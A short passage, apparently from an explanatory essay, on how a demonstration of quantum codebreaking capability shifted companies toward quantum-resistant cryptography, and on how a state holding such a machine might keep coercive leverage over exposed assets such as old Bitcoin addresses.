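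The result more clearly changed the advice of Symbolic Software, which began telling all its clients to design new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography. Although the company considered the evidence strong but not conclusive, it reasoned that preparing too early wastes some engineering work, while preparing too late could permanently expose private keys and data. As in the bargaining example, evidence can change behaviour without being conclusive.

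Both companies responded by removing the weakness. Google wanted that response, but a coercer would want a concession, and would lose leverage as its targets replaced their cryptography. Replacement is slow, though. Cloudflare gave itself until 2029, and some assets may never become safe. Babbush and colleagues estimate that an old type of Bitcoin address, which exposes its public key, holds more than 1.7 million bitcoins, and owners who have lost their secret keys can't move their coins to a safer address. A state that had the machine could therefore keep some of its leverage for years after proving it.

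It is harder to judge from this case how a government would respond to such a proof. Google was trying to help the people it warned and asked them to do only what they already had reason to do, so they gained nothing by pretending not to believe it.
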